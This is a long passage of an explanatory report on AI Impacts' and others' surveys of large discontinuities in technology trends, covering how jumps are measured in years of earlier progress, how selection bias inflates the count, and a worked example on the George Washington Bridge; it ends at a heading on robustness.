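# Surveys of large discontinuities across many technology trends

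## What the surveys count and why they were begun

Explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, as Katja Grace reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop. It calculated in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that a gain that large would have taken around seven thousand years at the earlier rate.

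A technological discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure of a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. Researchers have long debated whether technologies usually improve this way or by small steps. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes two camps. Basalla and others hold that invention is the accumulation of many minor improvements, while Tushman and Anderson, among others, hold that sudden shifts interrupt long periods of gradual change. Sood and his colleagues found the earlier research inconclusive. Individual cases cannot settle the question because each camp can cite many, so several researchers have counted discontinuities across many technologies. One of these surveys, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), covered 38 trends, most of them chosen because they looked likely to contain discontinuities,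 and found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at once.

### The terms

A *metric* is a quantity that measures progress in a technology, such as the length of the longest bridge span. A *trend* is the record of one metric over time. One technology can have several trends, and they can differ. Nuclear weapons were an enormous advance in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. The claim that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity is therefore incomplete without a metric.

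A *discontinuity*, or *jump*, is an advance that puts a metric at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. The *size* of the jump is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that passed since the last record. Suppose the longest bridge span is 500 metres and has been growing by 10 metres a year. Five years later, a bridge opens with a span of 800 metres. The extra 300 metres would have taken 30 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 25 years.

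That calculation uses *linear extrapolation*, which continues a trend by a fixed amount each year. *Exponential extrapolation* continues it by a fixed percentage. If the span had been growing by 2 percent a year, the same bridge would represent about 24 years of progress, and the jump would shrink to about 19 years. The size of the jump also depends on the *reference period*, the stretch of earlier data from which a researcher calculates the past rate. If bridges had barely grown for a century and then grown quickly for a decade, a rate based on that last decade would give a much smaller jump than one based on the whole record.

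Years are a convenient unit because they can be used to compare bridges and explosives, which have no other unit in common. Measuring in years also means that a modest gain counts as a very large jump if it follows centuries of almost no progress.

Jumps of 10 to 100 years are *moderate* and jumps of 100 years or more are *large*; *substantial* covers both. A *robust* discontinuity is one that a researcher judged to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. This extra label is useful because many trends are short, noisy or full of gaps, and it is not surprising when a new point misses a line drawn through such data. The label does not depend on a statistical test. Grace made the judgements in the AI Impacts survey and counted 20 of its 88 substantial jumps as robust.

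An *event* is a single development that causes one or more discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, caused a jump in three trends: the tallest structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure ever, and the tallest freestanding structure of its time. Grace prefers to count events rather than jumps, because anyone can raise the number of jumps by inventing trends that closely resemble existing ones. The number of jumps is more meaningful relative to the number of trends examined. The 88 jumps in the survey came from 63 events.

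In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace said that AI Impacts measured how much progress happened "in one go", but conceded that it is not quite clear what one go is. If many small steps came within ten minutes, she would be open to checking the metric every ten minutes and treating them as a single leap.

### Fast progress and first steps from zero

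A metric can improve very quickly without a jump if it was already improving quickly. Telecommunications is the clearest example. AI Impacts multiplied the bandwidth of each communication technology by the distance it covered, tracked the product from 1840 to 2015, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

A change of pace is also different from a jump in level. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The surveyors also measured a jump in book production around then, but it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and Grace considered the new growth rate the clearer effect. Land speed records are a more extreme example. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years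 when it compared the records with a straight line through their whole history, because the new records came so close together that none stood far above the long-run average. With shorter reference periods, it found four moderate jumps in the same data, the largest of 25 years.

The survey also leaves out a metric's first step up from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) gives the example of Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters presumably went from zero to one. There had been no earlier progress, so by the usual arithmetic the first scooter was worth infinitely many years of progress. Every metric that starts at zero has one such step, so including them would turn the survey into a count of new things.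 The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a related rule, adopted for practical reasons. The researchers consider a point as a possible jump only if there are at least two earlier data points, because with fewer there is no earlier trend.

The exclusion could cause a survey of existing trends to miss something important, because a new technology may start at a high value on a metric that nobody had reason to track before. The first aeroplanes did not go far or fast, but they were 40 feet wide, and no inventor had worked up to that width from an aircraft the size of an albatross. Wingspan matters little to society, but another invention might start high on a metric that does matter.

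AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also move some broader metric that people had already measured. If a machine's new trait transformed the economy, for example, the change would show up in the ability to turn resources into profit. Nuclear weapons are a good example, since energy per kilogram of explosive already had a long history when fission bombs first appeared in 1945. The reply works only if the researchers have looked at the right broad metrics, and AI Impacts says it may have systematically failed to.

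In an AXRP interview, Grace described a case where she would expect a sudden jump. If programmers spent decades improving chess programs and someone then wrote a program for "shmess", an invented game much like chess, performance at shmess would go from zero to very good almost immediately. Most of the work behind that performance would already have been done on chess, so it would not show up in a trend for shmess alone.

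### Why AI Impacts wanted a count

The group wanted evidence on a dispute about AI. Some people expect AI to progress rapidly and with little warning. One of their reasons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, is that algorithms do not need factories, so a lucky train of thought could in principle be enough for a sudden advance. Other people expect AI to improve as most things do, with each system a little better than the one before.

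The answer affects what is worth doing now. AI Impacts argues that if advanced AI comes with a large jump, it is more likely to shift power on a large scale, to come sooner than forecasters predicted, and to be dangerous. Researchers would then do better to study how to prepare and what warning people might get than to project when current trends will reach human level. Gradual progress leaves time, and Grace told AXRP that it may also give people other improving technologies that could help.

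AI Impacts split the problem into a *base rate* and evidence specific to AI. The base rate is how often large jumps happen across technologies, before considering anything particular to AI. The rarer they are, the stronger the argument a person needs to predict one for AI. The evidence specific to AI can raise or lower the estimate, and some of it can come from the survey itself. People who expect a jump in AI sometimes argue that progress on conceptual problems is especially prone to jumps, and a researcher can use a collection of past jumps to check whether they occurred where that argument predicts.

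AI Impacts used the base rate to answer one such argument, which holds that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm and that whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare, so simplicity alone cannot make a jump likely. It wrote this before the survey was finished, when it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years. By April 2020 Grace thought that jumps were more common than she had previously believed, "though still not that common". This somewhat weakens the reply, which depends on jumps being rare.

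The count also bears on only part of the dispute. In the interview with AXRP, Grace separated progress before AI can contribute much to AI research from progress afterwards, when AI that improves AI might set off a very fast feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. She did not think the smooth record of other technologies would be a good argument against a strong explosion, because such an event would be too unusual for the comparison. But an explosion that appears out of nowhere requires an earlier jump in how useful AI is for AI research, and the historical record is relevant to that jump.

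A more basic objection is that a smooth graph is the wrong thing to look for. A commenter raised it with Nuño Sempere, a researcher who published his own survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, in 2020. The commenter wrote that a few specialists may watch a number climb for years while everyone else is taken by surprise, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. The commenter is right about disruption, and a count of jumps is a poor guide to how many people a technology will catch unprepared. But forecasters want to know something narrower, which is whether someone with the earlier data could have seen the advance coming, and the size of a jump in years is a reasonable measure of that.

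### The project from 2015 to 2021

AI Impacts posted its first list, *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress*, on 31 December 2014 and the main project page in February 2015. Researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, had founded the group. According to Jeremy Hsu's *Discover* article *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, some of the group's money came from Elon Musk through a Future of Life Institute grant programme.

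That August the group asked the public for examples of abrupt progress. Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, presented the scheme as an experiment in research methods, and AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each good example. The group then knew of two, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors (materials that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures well above the previous record). It wanted further examples to be large, to concern a broad category of things, and, if possible, to have happened within a year; the rapid spread of one version of one program would be of little interest. Entrants had to name both a cause and the metric it affected. The offer closed in November 2016. Because the group asked only for cases of abrupt progress, the resulting collection is limited in what it can show about technology in general.

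Various people worked on the cases over the next few years, using different methods. In 2019 AI Impacts tried to make the methods more consistent across the collection. Several case studies followed in February 2020, and Grace reported the main results on 13 April 2020. Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo are the investigation's primary authors. AI Impacts last updated the project page in March 2021.

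In 2015 the group put the nuclear jump at about 6,000 years, and it later revised this to about 7,000. Grace wrote that she had corrected so many errors that she could not imagine there were none left. She would not have been surprised if the list of ten events changed by one or two entries, but she would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

### The other surveys

Sempere took fifty technologies from a list on Wikipedia and judged, mostly from their encyclopedia entries, that 19 had a discontinuity. Sood and colleagues, who write for managers choosing between rival products, modelled the performance of 25 technologies in six markets as a series of steps with waits between them. Tushman and Anderson's 1986 study, the oldest of the group, examines what sudden technical change does to the firms in an industry. It covers airlines, cement and minicomputers, according to the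 summary in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*.

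## How the technologies, metrics and data were chosen

AI Impacts expanded its survey from a few striking cases. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) described the first list. Grace and her colleagues had researched each case only enough to check that progress had been abrupt and to estimate its pace before and during the jump. They still had many other claims to check, and Grace asked readers for more.

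### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

The group gathered about ninety suggestions. Some came from people who answered its questions on Facebook and Quora, wrote in privately or entered the bounty scheme. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs and noting their subjects, or came across them while working on other suggestions. Some suggestions named a quantity, such as building heights, and others named a single achievement, such as the Burj Khalifa.

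For the bounty, AI Impacts preferred changes more than 20 times as large as a normal year's progress. Entrants also had to send sources, and the group expected these to include a record of some metric over time, so an unrecorded jump was unlikely to win.

AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists around fifty suggestions that never became finished case studies, with what the researchers knew about each at the time. For many, they had only the suggestion itself, such as Kevlar for the protection body armour gives per unit of weight, nuclear power for how long a submarine can stay under water, or the MP3 format for audio compression.

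Poor data left other cases unresolved. One source puts the price of aluminium at $8 a pound in 1887 and $0.58 in 1895, after a fall of only $1 in the previous fifteen years. At that earlier rate, the drop of $7.42 would have taken about 111 years rather than eight, so it would count as a large jump. But there are no price records for most of those eight years, and other sources suggest that some of the figures are wrong by orders of magnitude.

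Some suggestions looked less impressive on closer inspection. One source credited a cooled infrared detector with 10,000 times the sensitivity of uncooled ones, but the researchers found at least four detectors of intermediate sensitivity, spread fairly evenly across the gap. The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, used around 60 percent less energy than a method from eight years earlier, but the step before it had apparently saved at least 50 percent in two years. AI Impacts first classed the Haber process as no substantial discontinuity, then withdrew the verdict because of a complication in the data. The other fifty include cases like aluminium as well as cases like infrared detectors, so it is hard to say whether finishing them would have raised or lowered the share of trends with jumps.

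The finished survey has 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, particle accelerators, syphilis and chess programs. The trends are spread unevenly. Four are about the height of structures, and three of the 21 areas concern how fast passengers, short messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

### Choosing a metric

A suggestion such as "the cotton gin" is not yet something a researcher can measure. A gin removes the seeds from cotton so that people can use the fibre for cloth, and a better gin could improve many different quantities. AI Impacts listed eight, including:

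- cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
- cotton ginned per worker per day by actual users
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of injuries to workers
- how widespread gins are

Even these metrics are not fully specific, because a researcher also has to choose sources for the figures. In practice, the metric may be closer to "cotton ginned per day, according to sources I can find online in a day".

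AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The researchers would ideally have used cost, which is closer to what people were trying to improve, but output per person is simpler and historical sources often report it. Gins with the same output per person can differ in cost. Suppose one gin cleans 100 pounds a day with one worker and another cleans 200 pounds with two. Both clean 100 pounds per worker, but if the machines cost the same, ginning with the second costs less, because a planter needs half as many machines.

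Joseph Eve's cotton gin of 1788 is an example of the difference. It fed itself and ran on animals, wind or water, so it needed few workers. Measured by output per person, it looks like a jump of at least a thousand years, although AI Impacts suspects that missing records may explain much of that. But the machine was expensive and needed a mill and a building that could withstand the vibration, so its advantage in cost must have been smaller than its advantage in output per person. Foot-powered gins, which were cheaper but needed skilled workers, remained in use until the mid-1860s.

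Whether Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin produced a jump could depend on the metric. The researchers' best guess is that output per person jumped moderately. They were unsure about cost, because the gin damaged the fibre but could also process short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow and had been hard to clean. A third possible metric, American cotton production, shows no jump, because it was already rising quickly before 1793 and continued on a similar path afterwards.

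The group often collected several related trends for one technology, depending largely on what data it could find. Checking several metrics gives a technology more chances to show a jump. The survey also counts the smooth metrics as trends, which partly corrects for this but cannot correct for metrics that the researchers never considered or gave up on.

### What the researchers looked for and what they ruled out

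AI Impacts chose both areas and metrics using three criteria: a jump seemed likely, clear data was easy to collect, and any jump would be interesting enough to be worth finding. The researchers often started investigating a metric, then set it aside or gave up on it.

The last criterion excludes silly metrics. The group's examples include weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household discovered a cheap grocery store, and the number of live fish in Times Square. The criterion also excludes close variants of metrics already known to contain a jump. If explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb will probably jump too.

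The researchers did not apply this last rule very strictly. Grace notes that three of the structure-height trends are identical for much of their early history, so a single pyramid could cause a jump in all three. The records for carrying passengers and weapons across the Atlantic generally moved together until 1957, when the first intercontinental missile made them diverge. These are all natural things to measure, unlike the seltzer deliveries, but they are not independent, and a reader who treats the 38 trends as 38 separate tests will overestimate how much evidence the survey provides.

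### Collecting the data

Data for some trends came from existing datasets. For the rest, the researchers searched online until they thought they had found most of what was readily available, or had at least covered the periods that mattered. They concentrated on the years just before a suspected jump, because a few missing records there can make a series of small steps look like one large one. A gap between two records of nearly the same value matters much less, since no large advance can have occurred between them.

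When a figure was uncertain, the researchers recorded the highest value they were confident had been reached. If a machine managed between 10 and 12 units in 1909, they entered 10. When a date was uncertain, they used the end of the interval, so they entered 2015 for progress made sometime between 2010 and 2015.

These rules are usually conservative for the advance in question, because a lower value or a later date makes its jump smaller. But they make the next advance's jump larger, because it starts from a lower value or follows after a shorter wait. AI Impacts was aware of the problem with values, and said it might add a note where the higher figure was likely and would affect the next point.

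The researchers did not test data points that had fewer than two predecessors, points whose values were too ambiguous, or points where they suspected that earlier data were missing. Such points could still help to establish a trend.

The researchers sometimes used inference to fill gaps in the data. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, they had no long record of the world's largest ships, but they did have one for the Royal Navy's largest warships. The world's largest ship can never be smaller than the navy's largest, and according to AI Impacts, it was only about 4 percent larger three years before the *Great Eastern*. The world record therefore cannot have been growing much faster than the navy's, so the navy's growth rate is a reasonable stand-in. This is a good argument, though it depends on the researchers having correctly identified the largest ship of the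 time.

Old sources required more judgement. Most of the figures for early cotton gins were second- or third-hand, and AI Impacts sorted them into credible and non-credible claims, warning that some were probably in the wrong group. It rejected Whitney's own estimate, equivalent to 1,250 pounds per person per day, because estimates for slightly later gins were below 400. It used the date of each claim because invention dates were hard to find, so a gin may be older than its place in the trend suggests.

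AI Impacts' *Continuity of progress*, an index of the case studies, includes a January 2023 notice that the telecommunications page has uncorrected errors. The group thinks the errors probably do not affect its conclusion that telecommunications had no jumps.

### Which way the selection pushes the count

AI Impacts acknowledges that its collection probably has far more large jumps than an ordinary set of trends would, because it looked for trends that might contain them. It wanted to learn roughly how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen. It did not try to measure their frequency in a well-defined class of metrics, partly because good data are rare, and it followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. AI Impacts says the results can serve at most as "a loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar technological trends.

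A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 10 percent of all trends contain a large, robust jump, and that people are four times as likely to suggest a trend that has one. For every 90 suggested trends without a jump, there would then be 40 with one, so about 31 percent of suggested trends would have a jump, close to the 32 percent the survey found. Nobody knows whether the real preference was fourfold, but it would not have to be extreme to triple the apparent frequency.

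Nuño Sempere made the same criticism in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He argued that a search for jumps cannot show how common they are, so he used a ready-made list instead.

Selection can also distort comparisons within the survey. Grace points out that two kinds of trend might have jumps equally often, but outsiders might be better at spotting them in one kind. The surveyed trends of that kind would then mostly have jumps, while those of the other kind would not. Sixteen of the 38 trends measure what the group calls product features, which are desirable characteristics of usable things, such as the size of a ship. They averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Grace sees this as some evidence that the group succeeded in steering towards trends with jumps. But she also suggests that product features may be easier to measure, which would make researchers more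 likely to choose them and to find their jumps.

She also gives a reason to think the steering was not very effective. Many of the suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, and the researchers found many others where they were not particularly looking. If the suggestions were a poor guide, the sample may be less slanted than the group intended.

The second caveat, unlike the first, is a reason the count could be too low. The researchers searched many trends over only part of their history, so they did not count jumps outside that period. They followed chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and superconducting temperatures only up to 1993. For image recognition, they had two years of earlier competition results. Poor data had a similar effect. Grace reports that for seven trends, the researchers usually had so little information that they were mostly asking whether one particular development might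 have been a jump. None of the seven produced one, and leaving them out would raise the share of trends with a large, robust jump to about 39 percent.

Short searches matter most for questions about whether a trend *ever* had a jump. They affect the rate of jumps per year less, because a shorter search also covers fewer years. Of the 20 trends with at least one substantial jump, 70 percent had a second. That figure rose to 78 percent when AI Impacts counted only the trends it had searched enough to find another. The difference is modest, but the comparison leaves out trends where the researchers found no jump, and an incomplete search could have hidden the first jump in those.

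Because of these gaps, the survey's frequencies are only "something like an upper bound", in the group's words. The preference for suspected jumps is probably the stronger of the two effects, since it influenced the collection from the start, but nobody has measured either one properly. A more random sample of trends would help, and Grace listed one among the things to look at next.

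## How a jump is measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts illustrates its calculation with an invented case. A metric that has been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so subtracting the five years it took gives a jump of 95 years.

In a real trend nobody supplies the rate, and the researcher has to work it out from the earlier records. The full procedure is:

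1. Choose the earlier record at which the reference period starts.
2. Decide whether progress in that period was linear or exponential.
3. Calculate the average rate between the first and last records in the period.
4. Divide the new advance by that rate, to get the years of progress it represents.
5. Subtract the years that passed since the last record.

Let m₀ be the value of the metric at the start of the reference period and t₀ its date. Let m₁ and t₁ be the value and date of the last record before the new advance, and m₂ and t₂ those of the advance itself. For linear progress, the size of the jump in years is:

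(m₂ − m₁) ÷ [(m₁ − m₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)] − (t₂ − t₁)

For exponential progress, it is:

ln(m₂ ÷ m₁) ÷ [ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)] − (t₂ − t₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Equal percentage increases add equal amounts to a logarithm, so the second formula is the first with logarithms in place of the raw values. In both formulas, the part in square brackets is the earlier rate of progress.

AI Impacts calculated the rate from only two records rather than fitting a line through all the points. The records in between affect the result only by influencing which period and trend shape the researcher chooses. The figures are therefore easy to check but sensitive to mistakes about the last record before the jump. Suppose the metric in the invented case had risen from 400 to 600 over a century, and the researchers had missed a record of 650 from the same year as the 600. The true rate would be 2.5 units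 a year and the true advance 150 units, so the jump would be 55 years instead of 95. Missing the record makes the earlier rate look too low and the advance too large, and both errors enlarge the jump.

The subtraction in the last step matters most after a long pause. Suppose the metric stayed at 600 for 100 years and then rose at once to 800. The rise equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but 100 years have passed, so the jump is zero. A straight line extended from the earlier records would also have reached 800 that year.

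This rule is needed because bridge records move in steps, with each record standing until somebody builds a longer bridge. If a new record comes every twelve years, an ordinary one represents about twelve years of progress, and without the subtraction every record would count as a jump. The disadvantage is that the method ignores the surprise of progress resuming after a long pause. People who had seen no progress for a century would have had good reason to stop expecting any, and the sudden arrival of 200 units would astonish them. AI Impacts would not count this as a jump if it only returned progress to the old line, because it counts only progress beyond that line.

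### The George Washington Bridge

The George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, opened in 1931 with a main span, the distance between its two towers, of 3,501 feet. The engineer David Blockley notes that the previous record was 1,850 feet, held by the Ambassador Bridge. That bridge had opened in Detroit two years earlier. AI Impacts started its reference period with the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales, which opened in 1826 with a span of 577 feet.

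| Step | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from 1826 to 1929 | 1,850 − 577 = 1,273 feet | ln(1,850 ÷ 577) = 1.165 |
| Average rate over 103 years | 12.36 feet a year | 0.0113 a year (about 1.1 percent) |
| Advance in 1931 | 3,501 − 1,850 = 1,651 feet | ln(3,501 ÷ 1,850) = 0.638 |
| Advance divided by rate | 133.6 years | 56.4 years |
| After subtracting two years | about 132 years | about 54 years |

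The linear figure comes from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, and the exponential figure was calculated for this report from the same inputs. The exponential figure of 54 years is a moderate jump, so using it would remove the bridge from the survey's list of ten events.

The researchers were not certain that growth was linear, so they gave the exponential reading a weight of 40 percent for this bridge. The weighted arithmetic mean is about 101 years and the weighted geometric mean is about 92, which puts the jump very close to the border between moderate and large.

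### Why the span was so long

Grace was not sure what made the bridge so long. She pointed out that the crossing is unusually busy, and that a new theory of bridge design allowed a much thinner deck than those of earlier long suspension bridges. Histories of the bridge support both suggestions and add others.

A suspension bridge that left the Hudson clear at New York had to beat the record span by at least 75 percent. In 1894 *Maximum Span Practicable for Suspension Bridges*, by the US Army engineers Raymond, Bixby and Burr, put the river's clear width there at 2,800 feet or more. The longest suspension span at the time was the Brooklyn Bridge, at just under 1,600 feet. Commercial interests protested strongly against any pier in the channel. A pier near the middle would have obstructed ships least, but firm ground there was too deep for a foundation.

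Engineers had thought for decades that a much longer span was possible. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Othmar Ammann's Glory*, Gustav Lindenthal proposed a Hudson bridge with nearly twice Brooklyn's span in 1888. The company that planned to bridge the river preferred a design with a pier, and its chief engineer said that a single span of 3,000 feet was not feasible. New York's Chamber of Commerce asked Washington Roebling, who had overseen the building of the Brooklyn Bridge, for a second opinion. According to Columbia University Libraries' *The Chamber of Commerce of New York*, he said that it was feasible but thought it might not be the right time to raise the money. Raymond and his colleagues calculated a practical maximum of 4,335 feet for a suspension bridge carrying six railway tracks, a figure they called conservative.

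So the span that opened in 1931 was well within what the Army's engineers had judged practicable 37 years before. The main changes were in the cost and who would pay it. By 1923, Lindenthal's plan had grown to twelve railway tracks and twenty vehicle lanes, and would cost at least $200 million. His former assistant, Othmar Ammann, proposed a lighter bridge, mainly for cars, which eventually cost less than $60 million. Blockley writes that Ammann saved a great deal by assuming lighter traffic and by using deflection theory, which accounts for how a bridge moves under its load. Ammann also relied on the weight of the deck and cables to keep the bridge steady. This let him make the deck only 1/350 as deep as the span was long, instead of the usual 1/60, according to Structure Magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*.

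Materials had improved too. Each wire in the cables could bear at least 240,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 170,000 for the Brooklyn Bridge, and builders could string the wires 16 times as fast. But the use of stronger wire also depended partly on price. Raymond and his colleagues had noted in 1894 that manufacturers could already supply wire stronger than 300,000 pounds per square inch, but that it cost too much to use in bridges.

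The last obstacle was political, because several public bodies and private investors had rival plans for crossing the Hudson, many of them for tunnels. *Politics and the Engineering Mind*, by Doig, credits Ammann with organising much of the public support for a bridge between 1923 and 1925. Early in 1925 both states passed laws that required the Port of New York Authority to take on the project. The Authority could pay for it with tolls, which appealed to New York's governor because the state might not have to use taxes.

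AI Impacts preferred span to total length partly because it expected span to reflect technology more than spending, since it is easier to use extra money to add spans to a bridge than to make each one longer. But at the Hudson, money and demand seem to have mattered at least as much as technology. People's ability to build long spans therefore probably jumped by much less than the 132 years measured from completed bridges.

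### Choosing the trend

AI Impacts left the reference period and the shape of the trend to researchers' judgement, with some general rules. Researchers assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They tended to treat it as linear if it did not bend upward, and leaned towards exponential if the shape was ambiguous. They did not usually look for better-fitting curves, although a hyperbola would have removed every jump in the trend for the Royal Navy's ships.

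Leaning towards an exponential trend is the cautious choice because it makes a jump equal to fewer years of earlier progress than a linear trend would. If an exponential curve and a straight line pass through the same two records of a rising metric, the exponential curve is higher after the second record, so it reaches any higher value sooner.

The bridge record grew by about 18 feet a year between the Menai bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, and by 5 to 6 feet a year from then until 1929. Because growth did not speed up in the century before 1931, the linear reading is the right one for this bridge under AI Impacts' rules, and 132 years is easier to defend than 54. Neither shape fits the whole history of bridges well, though, and AI Impacts warns that the sizes of its bridge jumps depend heavily on the choice of trend.

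The reference period can matter even more than the shape. The table gives the George Washington Bridge's jump, again calculated here, for four starting points. The earliest starting point is the oldest span in AI Impacts' data.

| Start of reference period | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 27 BC (105 feet) | 1,849 years | 433 years |
| Menai Suspension Bridge, 1826 (577 feet) | 132 years | 54 years |
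| Niagara Clifton Bridge, 1869 (1,260 feet) | 166 years | 98 years |
| Forth Bridge, 1890 (1,710 feet) | 458 years | 314 years |

Starting the trend in 1826, as AI Impacts does, gives the smallest jump in both columns, because an earlier start brings in many centuries of slow growth and a later one gives more weight to the slow decades before 1929. The bridge's jump is more than ten years in all eight estimates and more than a century in six of them, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

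AI Impacts did a little of this testing itself. Its bridge page lists eight jumps and marks five as robust because they remained jumps when the researchers tried different straight lines. Only those five are among the survey's 88. Grace used "robust" more strictly. She required a larger jump where the trend was more ambiguous, and the George Washington Bridge was the only bridge that passed.

Researchers also had to decide when a faster pace had become the new trend. AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that was basically flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply. A researcher might judge a new record in 1992 against linear progress since 1967 instead of exponential progress since 1900. The researchers generally switched to the faster trend only after two surprising records in a row, because a single one could be a fluke. They still measured the record after a first jump against the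 old, slow trend.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on which earlier trend it is measured against, as nineteenth-century bridges show. AI Impacts measured the Menai bridge as a jump of 146 years, and the Great Suspension Bridge, which opened in Switzerland in 1834 with a span of 889 feet, as a jump of 403 years. For the Niagara Clifton Bridge of 1869, it used a new trend starting in 1826 and found a jump of only 14 years. Against the older trend, which began in 1377, that bridge would have been about 119 years ahead.

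The researchers did not apply the rule mechanically to the bridge between those two, at Wheeling in West Virginia. It opened in 1849 with a span of 1,010 feet, and AI Impacts lists it as a jump of 70 years, which matches a calculation from the trend that began in 1377. But the Menai and Swiss bridges had already produced two jumps in a row, so the new trend should have applied under the third-point rule. Measured from 1826, the Wheeling bridge was about 12 years behind the trend. It is one of the three bridges that AI Impacts did not mark as robust.

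Waiting for a third point can make one lasting change in the pace of progress count as two jumps. The first record at the new pace may be a jump, and so may the second, because the researchers still compare it with the old pace.

### Describing the past or simulating a forecast

The researchers sometimes disagreed about what these calculations were for. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, traced this to confusion between two questions, how progress happened and how well a forecaster at the time would have done by assuming that the trend would continue. The same calculation often answers both because the trend before the jump was clear, but when the trend was unclear, the answers can differ greatly.

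Korzekwa's main example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Steamships had been getting faster for decades, but their records up to then could have fitted either a straight line or an exponential curve. Later ship voyages showed that the trend was linear. A researcher describing what happened can use that later evidence, and Korzekwa says that ships improving at their linear rate would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane. A forecaster in 1919 might reasonably have seen exponential growth, and would have been wrong by much less. The survey's own linear figure, in the summary by AI Impacts, is 351 years, while the exponential formula gives about 100 years from the same inputs.

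The two approaches also give different results when a modern researcher knows more than anyone did at the time. The bridge data combine records from different parts of the world, and probably no one person knew all of them. Secrecy can have the same effect. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that nobody knew the state of both the American and the German programmes when the first nuclear weapon exploded in 1945.

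In other cases people at the time knew something that the trend leaves out. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was nearly as large an advance over the first as the first had been over sending a letter by ship. But the first cable worked extremely badly, and the second worked about as well as good cables normally did. Someone forecasting between the two would have asked how soon anyone would pay for another expedition, or how long it would take to get a normal cable working, and would have got little help from extrapolating the earlier records.

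The George Washington Bridge is an even plainer case of a foreseeable jump. A straight line from 1826 through the 1929 record leads to a span of about 1,875 feet in 1931. But work on the bridge began in autumn 1927, before the previous record-holder had opened, so anyone who followed bridge-building in 1929 knew that a span of about 3,500 feet was coming. The 132-year figure fairly describes how far the bridge departed from the trend, but it is a poor guide to how surprised an informed person would have been.

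Korzekwa accepts that simulating forecasts would correct misleading results like the one for the second cable, and that good answers might be more useful to forecasters. Even so, he preferred to focus on description for the time being. Other projects can reuse a description more easily, for instance to find out how much a typical major advance improves on the technology before it. A description is also easier to compare across technologies, and it is a natural starting point for working out which forecasting methods would have succeeded.

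His other reason is that a simulation needs an imaginary forecaster. Researchers would have to guess what somebody would have predicted about weapons just before nuclear bombs were invented, and outsiders would find it hard to check the guess. This is a good argument against trying to reconstruct everything a well-informed person knew, but a weaker one against a simpler simulation that uses a fixed formula as the forecaster.

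Researchers call that simpler method hindcasting. Bailey, Bui and colleagues pretended to be at various dates in the past, forecast the prices of 62 technologies up to the present, and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran similar tests on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* In their model, a technology's cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each year, with some random variation. Such tests can show how far ordinary progress strays from its trend, which AI Impacts' formulas cannot. If forecasts from a trend are regularly off by 15 years, a jump of 20 years is unremarkable. For that comparison, AI Impacts relied on Grace's judgement of which jumps were robust.

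In practice, the survey's method mixes the two approaches. The researchers generally reassessed the trend at each point from the records up to then, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. But they assembled those records long afterwards, and for the steamships Korzekwa used later voyages to decide the shape of the curve.

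## The ten jumps of more than a century

Of the survey's 88 jumps, 39 were larger than a century, and Grace judged 14 of those robust. Ten events caused these 14 jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic for two each, and seven other events for one each.

### How Grace judged robustness

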